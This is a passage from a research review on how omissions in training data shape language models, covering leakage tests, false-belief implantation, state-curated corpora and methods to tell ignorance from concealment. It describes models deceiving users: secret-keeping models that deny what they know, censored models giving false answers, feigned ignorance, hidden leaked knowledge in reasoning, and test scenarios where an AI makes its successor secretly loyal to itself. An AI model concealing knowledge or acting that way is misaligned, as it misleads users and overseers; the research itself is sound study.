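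Fine-tuning raised Talkie's strict score for events before its cutoff from 2.9 percent to 34.5 percent. The fine-tuning used modern models, which may have supplied a few facts, but most of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer questions. TimeCapsuleLLM got no events right from before or after its cutoff.

A model that can't recall what is in its corpus will also fail to recall what leaked into it. Suppose a model has information about λ of the later events and shows it in its answers with probability *r*. The expected number of correct answers is λ*r*. If the test finds none, then λ*r* is probably below 3, because a true average of 3 would produce no correct answers only 5 percent of the time. This gives

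λ < 3/*r*.

Recall before the cutoff estimates *r*. The table applies the formula to the strict scores. TypewriterLM's score of 0.1 percent corresponds to one correct answer, so 4.74 replaces the 3 in the formula.

| Model | Recall before cutoff | Later events recalled | Later events it may have information about |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 0 of 1,025 | Up to 9 |
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 0 of 1,025 | Up to 103 |
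| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 5.6% | 0 of 1,246 | Up to 54 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned | 6.2% | 1 of 1,168 | Up to 77 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0 of 1,350 | No limit |

The two versions of talkie come from the same pretraining, so their limits differ because of how well each version answers, not how much leaked. It therefore makes sense to test whichever version of a model answers best.

Even these limits are probably too low. A model is less likely to recall a leaked event, which may appear in a single book, than a well-known event from before the cutoff, which may appear in hundreds. Talkie, for example, can recall some details of the Second World War, yet its strict leakage score is zero. About nine later events count as leaked under the relaxed standard.

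Luo and colleagues also warn that a list of events cannot detect every kind of leak. Later volumes could have brought social attitudes from after 1913 into the corpus, and a model might absorb them without learning any datable event.

### Deliberate gaps and naturally rare topics

An auditor of a history model knows the cutoff and can compare what the model knows about events before and after it. For most commercial models, the auditor doesn't know whether the training data was filtered by topic, and a model may know little about a subject only because few people write about it. No one seems to have directly tested whether an outsider can distinguish a filtered topic from one that is rarely written about.

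Gaps in a model's knowledge are fairly easy to detect by comparing it with a twin trained on unfiltered data. Marosi and Antal trained such a pair, each with 7 billion weights, and filtered text about the programming language Rust out of one model's data. When they stopped filtering, 17.6 percent of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7 percent of the twin's. After both models had trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the filtered model reached 37.4 percent and the twin was at 41.1 percent.

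Without the twin for comparison, the filtered model would probably have looked weak at a less common language. It still knew some Rust, because about 259,000 tokens of Rust text had slipped through the filter. A naturally rare subject would also have a small amount of text in the corpus. If a filter and natural rarity left exactly the same documents, they would produce the same model, and no test of the weights could show which had occurred.

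Outsiders rarely have access to a twin model trained without the suspected filter, but they can estimate what the model would have known by counting how often many subjects appear in a public web corpus and measuring how well the model does on each. Suppose a model correctly answers 30 percent of 400 questions about river treaties and 60 percent of 400 questions about other treaties, where each treaty in both sets appears on around a thousand web pages. The difference is about nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It is difficult to show that the suspected filter is the only relevant difference between the two sets, because river treaties might appear mainly in languages or on websites that the developer did not use.

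The shape of a gap could provide further evidence of filtering. A date filter cuts off every subject at the same point in time, which natural rarity would not do. A keyword filter might leave an even more specific pattern. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter left no document with two or more listed terms. Related terms tend to appear together in ordinary text, so a model usually assigns a higher probability to the others after one appears. A model trained on the filtered corpus might raise that probability less than it should. This possible test is not yet established, and models may infer enough from unlisted words to hide the pattern.

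Unlearning can also look like a gap in the training data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses an internal readout of whether a model recognises the content of a question. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.85 on material it knew and 0.35 on unknown items. After unlearning with RMU, its score on the known material fell to 0.39, close to the score for unknown items. When the unlearning covered only cybersecurity, the score for that subject fell to 0.34, while biology dropped from 0.91 to 0.68 and chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. A low score in one field, with higher scores in others, is therefore consistent with either a filtered corpus or a model that trained on the subject and later had its knowledge suppressed. Relearning tests are better suited to distinguishing the two cases.

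Even strong evidence of a filter would not show what the developer intended. A rule that removes duplicates or low-quality pages can also remove most of the text on a subject that nobody chose to target. An auditor who found that O'Brien and colleagues' models knew less about pandemic-era sport would be right that a filter was the cause, but wrong to conclude that the researchers wanted to hide the subject.

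An auditor's access to the model limits which of these methods they can use. Recall tests work through an ordinary chat service. Measuring surprise requires the probabilities the model assigns to a text the auditor has chosen, which a chat service may not provide, and reading internal signals requires the weights. For a closed model, the auditor may only be able to compare recall across carefully matched subjects, and post-training can change the model's answers without changing what it learned in pretraining.

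## How omissions change what a model believes

A gap in the training data can make a model wrong about subjects that remain in the corpus. Suppose the Treaty of Lindmark ended the river tolls, and a developer removes mentions of the treaty but keeps reports of a flood that destroyed several toll stations in 1874. A model trained on the remaining documents may conclude that the flood ended the tolls.

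### Testing whether a model believes a claim

Here, a model believes a claim if it gives the same answer however the question is worded, uses the claim when it reasons about other things, and keeps to it when challenged. A model that believes the flood ended the tolls will cite the flood whether the question is about tolls or merchants' costs. It will assume a flood when asked why the toll-keepers lost their jobs, and it won't change its answer just because a user disagrees.

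Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned these ideas into measurements. They fine-tuned models on false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the models used the claims by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance. They tested whether the claims persisted by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model's activations on the false claim resembled those on true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose similar criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy has to apply to a model's beliefs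 as a whole, since any single belief can be false.

Some philosophers doubt that "belief" is the right word. *Are language models rational?* (2024) says the easiest argument for it is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. But the same paper objects that not every representation is a belief. Someone who imagines a flood, for example, represents it without believing in it. Beliefs are correct only if they are true, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that internal representations may not count as beliefs if they don't guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

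The tests address the worry about steadiness, because a model whose answer changes with the wording fails them. They don't settle whether a model has mental states, but a developer doesn't need to settle that to find out what a model will tell users and what it will do with a claim. Models can also pass some tests and fail others. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, which had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

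### Removing a topic and removing one side of it

Removing a whole topic deletes documents on both sides of a claim, while one-sided filtering deletes mainly those on one side. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents on whether the river tolls made bread more expensive, 600 support the claim and 400 contradict it. The table shows how each kind of removal affects that balance.

| Change to the corpus | Affirm | Deny | Affirming share |
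|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Delete 90% of all the documents | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Delete 90% of the denials | 600 | 40 | 94% |
| Add 5,400 affirmations | 6,000 | 400 | 94% |

If *A* documents affirm a claim, *D* deny it, and a filter deletes a share *r* of the denials, then

affirming share = *A* / (*A* + (1 − *r*)*D*).

Deleting 90 percent of the denials multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by ten, here from 1.5 to 15. The same is true from any starting point, so a claim that only 100 of the 1,000 documents affirm would rise from 10 to 53 percent. The second case is more serious because a model that always gives its most probable answer would change its answer from no to yes, whereas it would have affirmed the first claim even before the filtering.

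Deleting 360 of the 400 denials shifts the balance between affirmations and denials as much as adding 5,400 affirmations. But a model trained on all 400 denials can probably explain the case against the claim, while a model trained on only 40 may not be able to.

A filter can be one-sided by accident. If a drug's critics describe what an overdose does and its promoters don't, a filter that removes text about poisons will delete mostly criticism of the drug.

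The arithmetic assumes that models follow the majority. The closest test is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), which trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and made up half of the corpus, the models showed no preference for the truth, so the training procedure itself did not pull them towards the right answer. When the wrong solutions made up 60 percent of the corpus, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of test pairs. When they made up 80 percent, this rose to 90 percent of test pairs.

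Scattered errors had less influence. When each wrong solution contained a random mistake, models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, although only half of the examples were correct. The advantage was small, and smaller models did not show it on one of the two corpora. Models also slightly favored the truth over one consistent false rule, which was built differently from the others, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, the results suggest that 400 denials that agree with one another will influence a model more than 400 that each propose a different alternative.

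The style of a document may matter too. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models facing conflicting claims lean towards formal texts with few spelling mistakes, and that larger models do so more. Forty denials in encyclopedias might therefore influence a model more than forty in forum posts. But when Slocum and colleagues changed how credible the people and institutions in their false documents seemed, it made little difference.

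### Text curated by governments

Governments that control the media create one-sided corpora on a large scale by deleting some text and publishing a lot of other text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, which is about 16 times larger and operates under Chinese censorship. Baidu Baike had no page for the June 4th Incident, the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, or for several well-known activists. On sensitive subjects, its rules allowed only government media as sources.

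Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They measured whether words such as "democracy" lay closer to positive words like "stability" or negative ones like "chaos", and found that the associations differed greatly between the two encyclopedias. Classifiers that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative also rated headlines about elections or protests differently depending on which embeddings they used, even though the rest of their training data was the same.

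This comparison measures the effect of slanted text better than the effect of missing text. Yang and Roberts could compare only words that appeared in both sets of embeddings, so they had to drop six of the words they had chosen. The encyclopedias also differ in what their existing pages contain, so the missing pages may explain only part of the result.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied text that governments add to the media rather than text they remove. They collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3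 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

To test the effect of scripted articles, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on them. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model's answer to whether China was an autocracy was yes, but after 64,000 articles the answer was that China is a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect than the scripted articles, so the subject matter alone does not explain the change.

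Evidence from commercial models is consistent with this. When people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in different languages, without knowing which language each question had been in, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For questions on other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly in that country, models also tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have other causes, such as ordinary patriotism in text that no government influenced.

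None of these experiments removed text from the training data. Waight and colleagues describe censorship as the counterpart of state-scripted news, and it should probably have a similar effect on the balance of text, because removing documents raises the share of those that remain. But they measured only the effect of adding text, and no one has trained matching models with and without the censored documents.

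Developers can respond to censorship by removing the topics it distorts from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language web data on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissent, such as LGBT rights. The paper's rationale is that the remaining text reflects only the official viewpoint because the alternatives are illegal. Removing these subjects replaces one-sided coverage with a gap, which the model may be able to fill from text in other languages. Filtering is harder for a language with little text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, so a strict filter could remove much of the text a model needs to learn the language.

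### What history models expect of the future

A date cutoff removes all sides of later debates, but the model still learns the expectations of earlier writers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, described a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. When asked whether a second world war was coming, the model answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away."

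These answers look like the outlook of someone living in 1930, except for the part about steamships. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so that part is closer to a nineteenth-century forecast, and talkie's corpus contains many nineteenth-century books. The cutoff sets the latest date a history model's training text can cover, but the model's picture of the world may mix all the periods before that date.

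The answer about war also isn't evidence of a firm belief. In the same conversation, talkie's replies included warnings about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Some details of the Second World War had also leaked into its corpus. A differently worded question might therefore produce the opposite answer. Nobody seems to have asked talkie about the next war in many different ways or argued with its reply, so these single chat answers don't measure its worldview.

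Post-training makes it harder to tell where such an outlook comes from. During post-training, Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller version of talkie began to answer in the style of internet lists after training with a modern model as judge. If a modern judge can change the format of the answers, it may also have rewarded a more balanced tone about war than most writers used in 1930.

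### Filtering text about AI

In a more controlled test of how an omission changes a model's behavior, Tice and colleagues trained four models that differed only in how much text about AI their training data contained. Each of the 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own goals against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

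| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added documents, which covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The stories of good behaviour affected both sets of questions, while the stories of misbehaviour affected only the article questions.

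A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model was close to indifferent. The filtered model, trained without the text about AI, clearly preferred the other action. Its preference may have come from what it had learned about how people ought to behave, or from which option sounded more respectable.

This filter was also partly one-sided. Part of its word list covered AI in general, but another part covered intelligent non-human characters described negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The results don't show whether the model improved because it knew less about AI or because the remaining stories portrayed machines more favorably.

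Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned almost nothing about such choices. If they are right, training a model on an argument together with the reply to it works better than leaving both out.

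Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour, which had done worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, did better than it afterwards. As with toxic text, post-training may correct a habit more easily if the model has learned to recognise it during pretraining. So a developer can't assume that removing bad examples from pretraining will improve the finished model.

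Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. They used eight wordings of the prompt, but choosing between two options is still a weak test of behavior, because a model that picks the honest option may act differently when it has tools and a long task.

### Training on falsehoods

A developer could also fill the gap with false information. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the falsified biology papers they added to midtraining, but saw no clear improvement over filtering alone. One set of papers contained errors that non-experts were not meant to notice, and the other was radically altered and full of references to high-school cell biology. The only benefit was that the models were slightly slower to learn the real subject afterwards, as measured by multiple-choice questions.

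The filtered models already scored at chance on fill-in questions, so their scores had little room to fall. The tests also could not show whether the models had come to believe any of the false statements, because the wrong options were not chosen to match those statements. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had not, because the team rewrote each paper separately and the errors did not form a coherent account. Krestnikov's results fit this explanation, since scattered errors had less influence than a consistent false rule.

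Slocum and colleagues based their method on consistency. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which one false claim was true, including background and consequences. They then used language models to write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

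For most claims, the resulting beliefs passed all the behavioural tests. The models used the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from those claims, and they usually defended them in debate. Letting another model, Qwen3 32B, reason for longer made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science or history.

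It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly than that they were realistic. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description could repeat the claim when asked, but they were worse at applying it elsewhere than models trained on more varied documents. Beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A developer can omit a claim without writing anything, but has no control over what the model will put in its place.

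### Defaults and openness to false claims

One argument is that omission is much safer than falsehood, because it leaves a model with defaults instead of false beliefs. If the model invents a different date for the treaty on each attempt, those dates fail the tests of belief, and a user who supplies the right date should be able to correct the model easily.

This argument works for arbitrary details but fails when the remaining text favours a wrong answer. The flood is one example, and Slocum and colleagues came across a real one by accident in their experiments. They chose surprising events that happened after their model's training cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. When the original model gave an answer, it already tended to agree with the false version, because it predicted that things would stay as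 they were. About half the time it declined to answer and explained that the event was after its cutoff. A model with a missing topic has no such date from which to infer that it lacks information.

The opposing argument is that a gap makes a model easier to mislead, because the model has nothing to contradict a false claim with. Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then searched for any linear probe that could tell them apart. This method detected most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. The training data contained nothing that contradicted the later events. But the claims about those events were also unusually plausible, and models tended to adopt a false claim more fully if they already considered it more probable. The experiment therefore can't separate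 the effect of missing evidence from the effect of plausibility, although removing the evidence against a claim should usually make it more plausible to the model.

False claims in a prompt may be a more immediate problem. Slocum and colleagues got an ordinary model to act on a false claim by putting it in the instructions, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged because it still had the correct information in its weights. A filtered model would lack that information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models readily used biology abstracts in their prompts to answer questions, and they would probably have used false abstracts too.

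Models' habits also provide some evidence. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. A few examples in the prompt led the filtered model into harmful answers much more easily than the other. They suspect that filtering can block precise knowledge, which a model can't pick up from a handful of examples, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which it can. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a partial exception, since removing text about AI improved its choices, but nobody tried to persuade it to choose differently.

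Both arguments can be right about the same model. Before anyone misleads it, a model trained without any text on a topic probably has few firm false beliefs about that topic, and those it has come from neighbouring text. It is also probably bad at recognising false claims about the topic that it encounters later. Researchers could test this directly by training a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline on the same false documents about the treaty, then counting how many each needs before it keeps giving the false date when challenged. If the filtered model needed 500 and the baseline 5,000, the gap would have reduced the number of documents needed to implant the false date by a factor of ten.

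## Telling ignorance from concealment

When a model responds "I have no record of a Treaty of Lindmark", the wording does not show whether it lacks the fact or is withholding it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists feigned ignorance as one way models refuse sensitive questions, using phrases such as "I can't recall" or suggesting the user look the subject up. A model that lacks the fact because its training data was filtered could respond the same way.

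A model can conceal a fact only if its weights contain the information and something keeps it out of the answers. The information normally comes from pretraining and the suppression from later training. If a developer filters every trace of the treaty out of the data before pretraining, later training has no knowledge of it to suppress. The model may still learn to deny that the treaty exists, but that denial would not be concealment.

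A model cannot conceal a fact that never reached it in any form. But a filter can miss documents, and a model can infer some removed facts from the text that remains. Fine-tuning, a prompt or a search tool can also supply a fact that the filter removed, and the model may then withhold it. An auditor therefore still has to find out whether the model lacks the fact.

### A partly filtered topic with refusals on top

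Suppose a developer filters river treaties out of the pretraining data and then, as a second safeguard, trains the model to refuse all questions about them. Of 200 treaty dates, the model doesn't know 160, learned 30 from documents the filter missed, and can infer the other 10. It refuses all 200 questions in the same words. Those refusals conceal an answer in only 40 cases, so neither "ignorant" nor "concealing" describes the model as a whole.

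An auditor who manages to remove the refusals can estimate the proportions. Let λ be the share of dates the model holds and *e* the share of those that the auditor's method brings out. If the model guesses among four options on all the other questions, its expected score is

λ*e* + (1 − λ*e*)/4.

With λ at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9, this gives 38.5 percent. But a model that holds 40 percent of the dates would get the same score if the method brought out only 45 percent of them. To separate the two cases, the auditor could estimate *e* by trying the method on a subject that the developer left in the corpus but made the model refuse to discuss in the same way.

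Rathi and Radford taught both filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions, but nobody seems to have removed those refusals to see what each model still knew.

Internal signs of refusal would not settle whether a model is ignorant or concealing something, either. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing information with those due to safety rules. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or otherwise unanswerable, a real but sensitive request, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average difference in activations between the refused and answerable prompts. The two differences pointed in similar directions in all six models, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer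 where they were most similar (identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0).

A probe fitted to separate sensitive requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe fitted to the questions was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the requests, where guessing gives 50 percent. An auditor who used the first probe to detect withheld knowledge would therefore often mistake ignorance for concealment.

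The two kinds of refusal became more distinct in the models' later layers, so a better probe might tell them apart. But finding that a model refused on safety grounds wouldn't show that it had the answer. For example, if river treaties were filtered from a model's pretraining data and then covered in its safety training, the model might treat every question about them as forbidden while knowing nothing about them.

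### Censored Chinese models

Several Chinese developers train their models to censor political subjects, so researchers can study concealment that they did not have to create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or make false claims, but sometimes answer correctly.

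The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To list the true facts for each question, they collected 20 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by a third model, which left more than 1,500. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times, and a fact counted as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

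The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, revealed 26 percent of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73 percent. This training did not supply the facts, so most of the increase must come from information the model already had. Changing the format of the prompt or placing unrelated conversations before the question also helped. Two of these methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed all the false answers.

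The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another system's and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Linear probes also detected false answers. The researchers had fitted them to pairs of identical statements on other subjects, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. When asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so a model's confession is a poor test of concealment.

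The study lacks a useful control, a model that never trained on these subjects but received the same honesty training. Some of the facts are easy to guess, such as that people use candles to remember the dead of Tiananmen. A model that had only become more willing to criticise the government might guess a few of them without knowing them. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole rise of 47 percentage points, but it could explain part of it.

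The 27 percent of facts that the smaller model never revealed are harder to classify. It may have hidden some of them, left some out of otherwise truthful answers, and never learned others because Chinese text on these subjects is one-sided. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results don't show how much of the models' silence on other questions is concealment.

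### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret, so that they could test detection methods against a known answer. One gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows a coded instruction in its prompt and refuses to reveal it.

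The first two models learned secrets that their training examples never stated. One inferred the word from 300 conversations containing hints, and the other inferred the gender from 500 questions and answers. Both learned to withhold the secret in the same round of fine-tuning. This shows that a model can infer information it was never told and also conceal it. The inference was easy, however, because pretraining had already taught the models what gold is and how advice for men and women tends to differ.

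The models' behaviour revealed the secrets. On questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the trained models did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt, while the model they were trained from did no better than chance. A model that denies a fact but keeps using it must have it in some form. An auditor could test for knowledge of the treaty in the same way, by asking whether particular barges owed a toll in 1873 or 1876. Right answers would suggest that the model knows about the treaty, although it could also get them from surviving records of the tolls.

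Cywiński and colleagues gave the results of each method to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret. The most effective methods had the secret-keeping model continue a piece of text instead of answering a question. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the user's gender and the coded instruction, but were much less effective for the secret word.

Reading the models' activations helped less when the question was about the secret itself, because a model can refuse such a question without activating the secret at all, so the lack of an internal signal is weak evidence of ignorance. In an early version of the study, the method was unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, because training on so few examples had biased the models' activations towards it. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

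### Facts that models encode but do not state

A model can also fail to state a fact it holds even when nobody has trained it to conceal that fact. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who someone's spouse was or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, then compared how well the models' output probabilities and a linear probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones. The probe did better for every model and every type of fact. On average, its score was 40 percent higher than the best score from output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

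For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In some of these cases, which made up 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. One question was which company produced the Volvo B58 bus, and the right answer was "Volvo Buses". Gemma gave most of its probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the full name "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that name first.

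Nobody had a reason to censor facts about bus manufacturers, so an auditor who found the same pattern for the Treaty of Lindmark could not conclude that anyone had taught the model to hide it. Selective failure would be better evidence of concealment. Suppose a model fails to state 10% of the facts it encodes about most treaties but 90% of those it encodes about river treaties. If the two groups are equally well known and the probe works equally well on both, ordinary trouble with recall would not explain the difference.

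### Informed models told to act ignorant

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore what it knows, for example to test its forecasts on past events. The simplest method is to tell it to use only information from before a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this instruction on three models. It worked for 82.5 percent of direct questions about later facts and 70 percent of questions about words whose meanings had changed. It worked for about 19 percent of questions when a later event affected the answer but the question did not mention that event. For instance, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic.

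Models trained to reason at length did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70 percent, compared with 13 to 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3. But the figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. With one version of the instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer in 14 percent of cases in the original study and 57 percent in a later study that kept only the questions every tested model could answer normally.

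In that later study, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) also collected 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They gave the model a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72 percent of the time. This rose to 89.5 percent when it first had to restate the cutoff and recall a relevant fact with its date.

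This measures successful denial, not ignorance. A model that said "no" to everything would score 100 percent, whereas a model that had never come across a battle might well say "yes" to a question that names it, or reply that it doesn't know.

Leaked knowledge can also improve a model's answers without appearing in them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 forecasting questions. Some were resolved before any model's training data ended, and others after every model's had ended. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Telling the models to use only information from before 2023 closed 48 percent of the gap in scores between the two groups.

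The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked for questions that only one of two models could know about. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, and GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions that neither could know about. This result supports leakage as the explanation, but it comes from only one pair of models.

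The models' written reasoning rarely revealed leaked knowledge. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of traces contained no later facts, a slightly higher share than for the other models, yet leaked knowledge helped them more. An auditor who relied on reading the traces would have wrongly concluded that these models were the more ignorant ones.

A model can also appear to know about later events when it does not. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) split models' explanations of their forecasts into separate claims and weighted each by its influence on the forecast. When the models were only instructed to respect a cutoff date, claims from after the cutoff made up 1.0 to 5.2 percent of the weighted total if the models could know the outcome. If they could not, the share was still 0.2 to 0.6 percent, because the models sometimes invented later events.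 Giving the models a search tool restricted to earlier dates raised the latter share to 16.7 to 18.5 percent, because later information got through the restriction.

Training works better than instructions. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, gave models a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, and trained them to explain whether each fact in the answer was available by that date, then give a verdict. At test time, the models answered the question directly. The table shows how often answers to direct questions revealed a later outcome, and what share of the facts in encyclopedia-style texts came from after the cutoff.

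| Model | Direct questions | Encyclopedia-style text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction only | 76.75% | 21.82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 0.75% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction only | 69.80% | 23.34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after training | 5.80% | 11.76% |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | 22.25% | 13.28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, instruction only | 20.50% | 16.86% |

The trained 7B model almost never revealed a later outcome when asked directly, so on that test it would look much like a model with a true gap. But its training taught it to judge facts by date and did not push it to forget them, and later facts still appeared when it wrote at length. The model had been taught a harmless form of silence. As Ding and colleagues point out, a test for leakage is informative only if the model had learned the later facts.

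### Models without the later data

For *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues trained a series of chat models, each on text up to a different year between 1999 and 2024. They removed anything from the post-training conversations that would have been unavailable or irrelevant before 2000. Twenty-six of the models then completed sentences about six major events. They got 76 of 80 right when the event fell within their training period and none of 76 when it came later.

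The models with earlier cutoffs gave wrong answers that were fluent and often drew on the past. Many completed a sentence about the crisis of 2020 with "Asian flu". No one had instructed them to conceal anything, and they had learned no later facts that could influence their answers to indirect questions.

The test is small, because the 156 completions concern only six events. The models are also weak. An automatic judge preferred their answers only 13 to 17 percent of the time when comparing them with those of a slightly larger model trained on about 31 times as much text. Comparing them with GPT-5.1 would therefore not separate ignorance from lack of ability. A fair comparison needs a model of the same size and quality that knows about the events.

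Invented items can also serve as a control. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models play people unfamiliar with an item, then compared their ratings of real items and invented counterparts. Even when the simulated person denied recognising the item, the models rated well-regarded real items 0.467 higher than their counterparts on the study's scale (confidence interval 0.361 to 0.576). Real names might simply sound better than invented ones, so it would help to repeat the comparison with a model that cannot know the items.

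### A worked diagnosis

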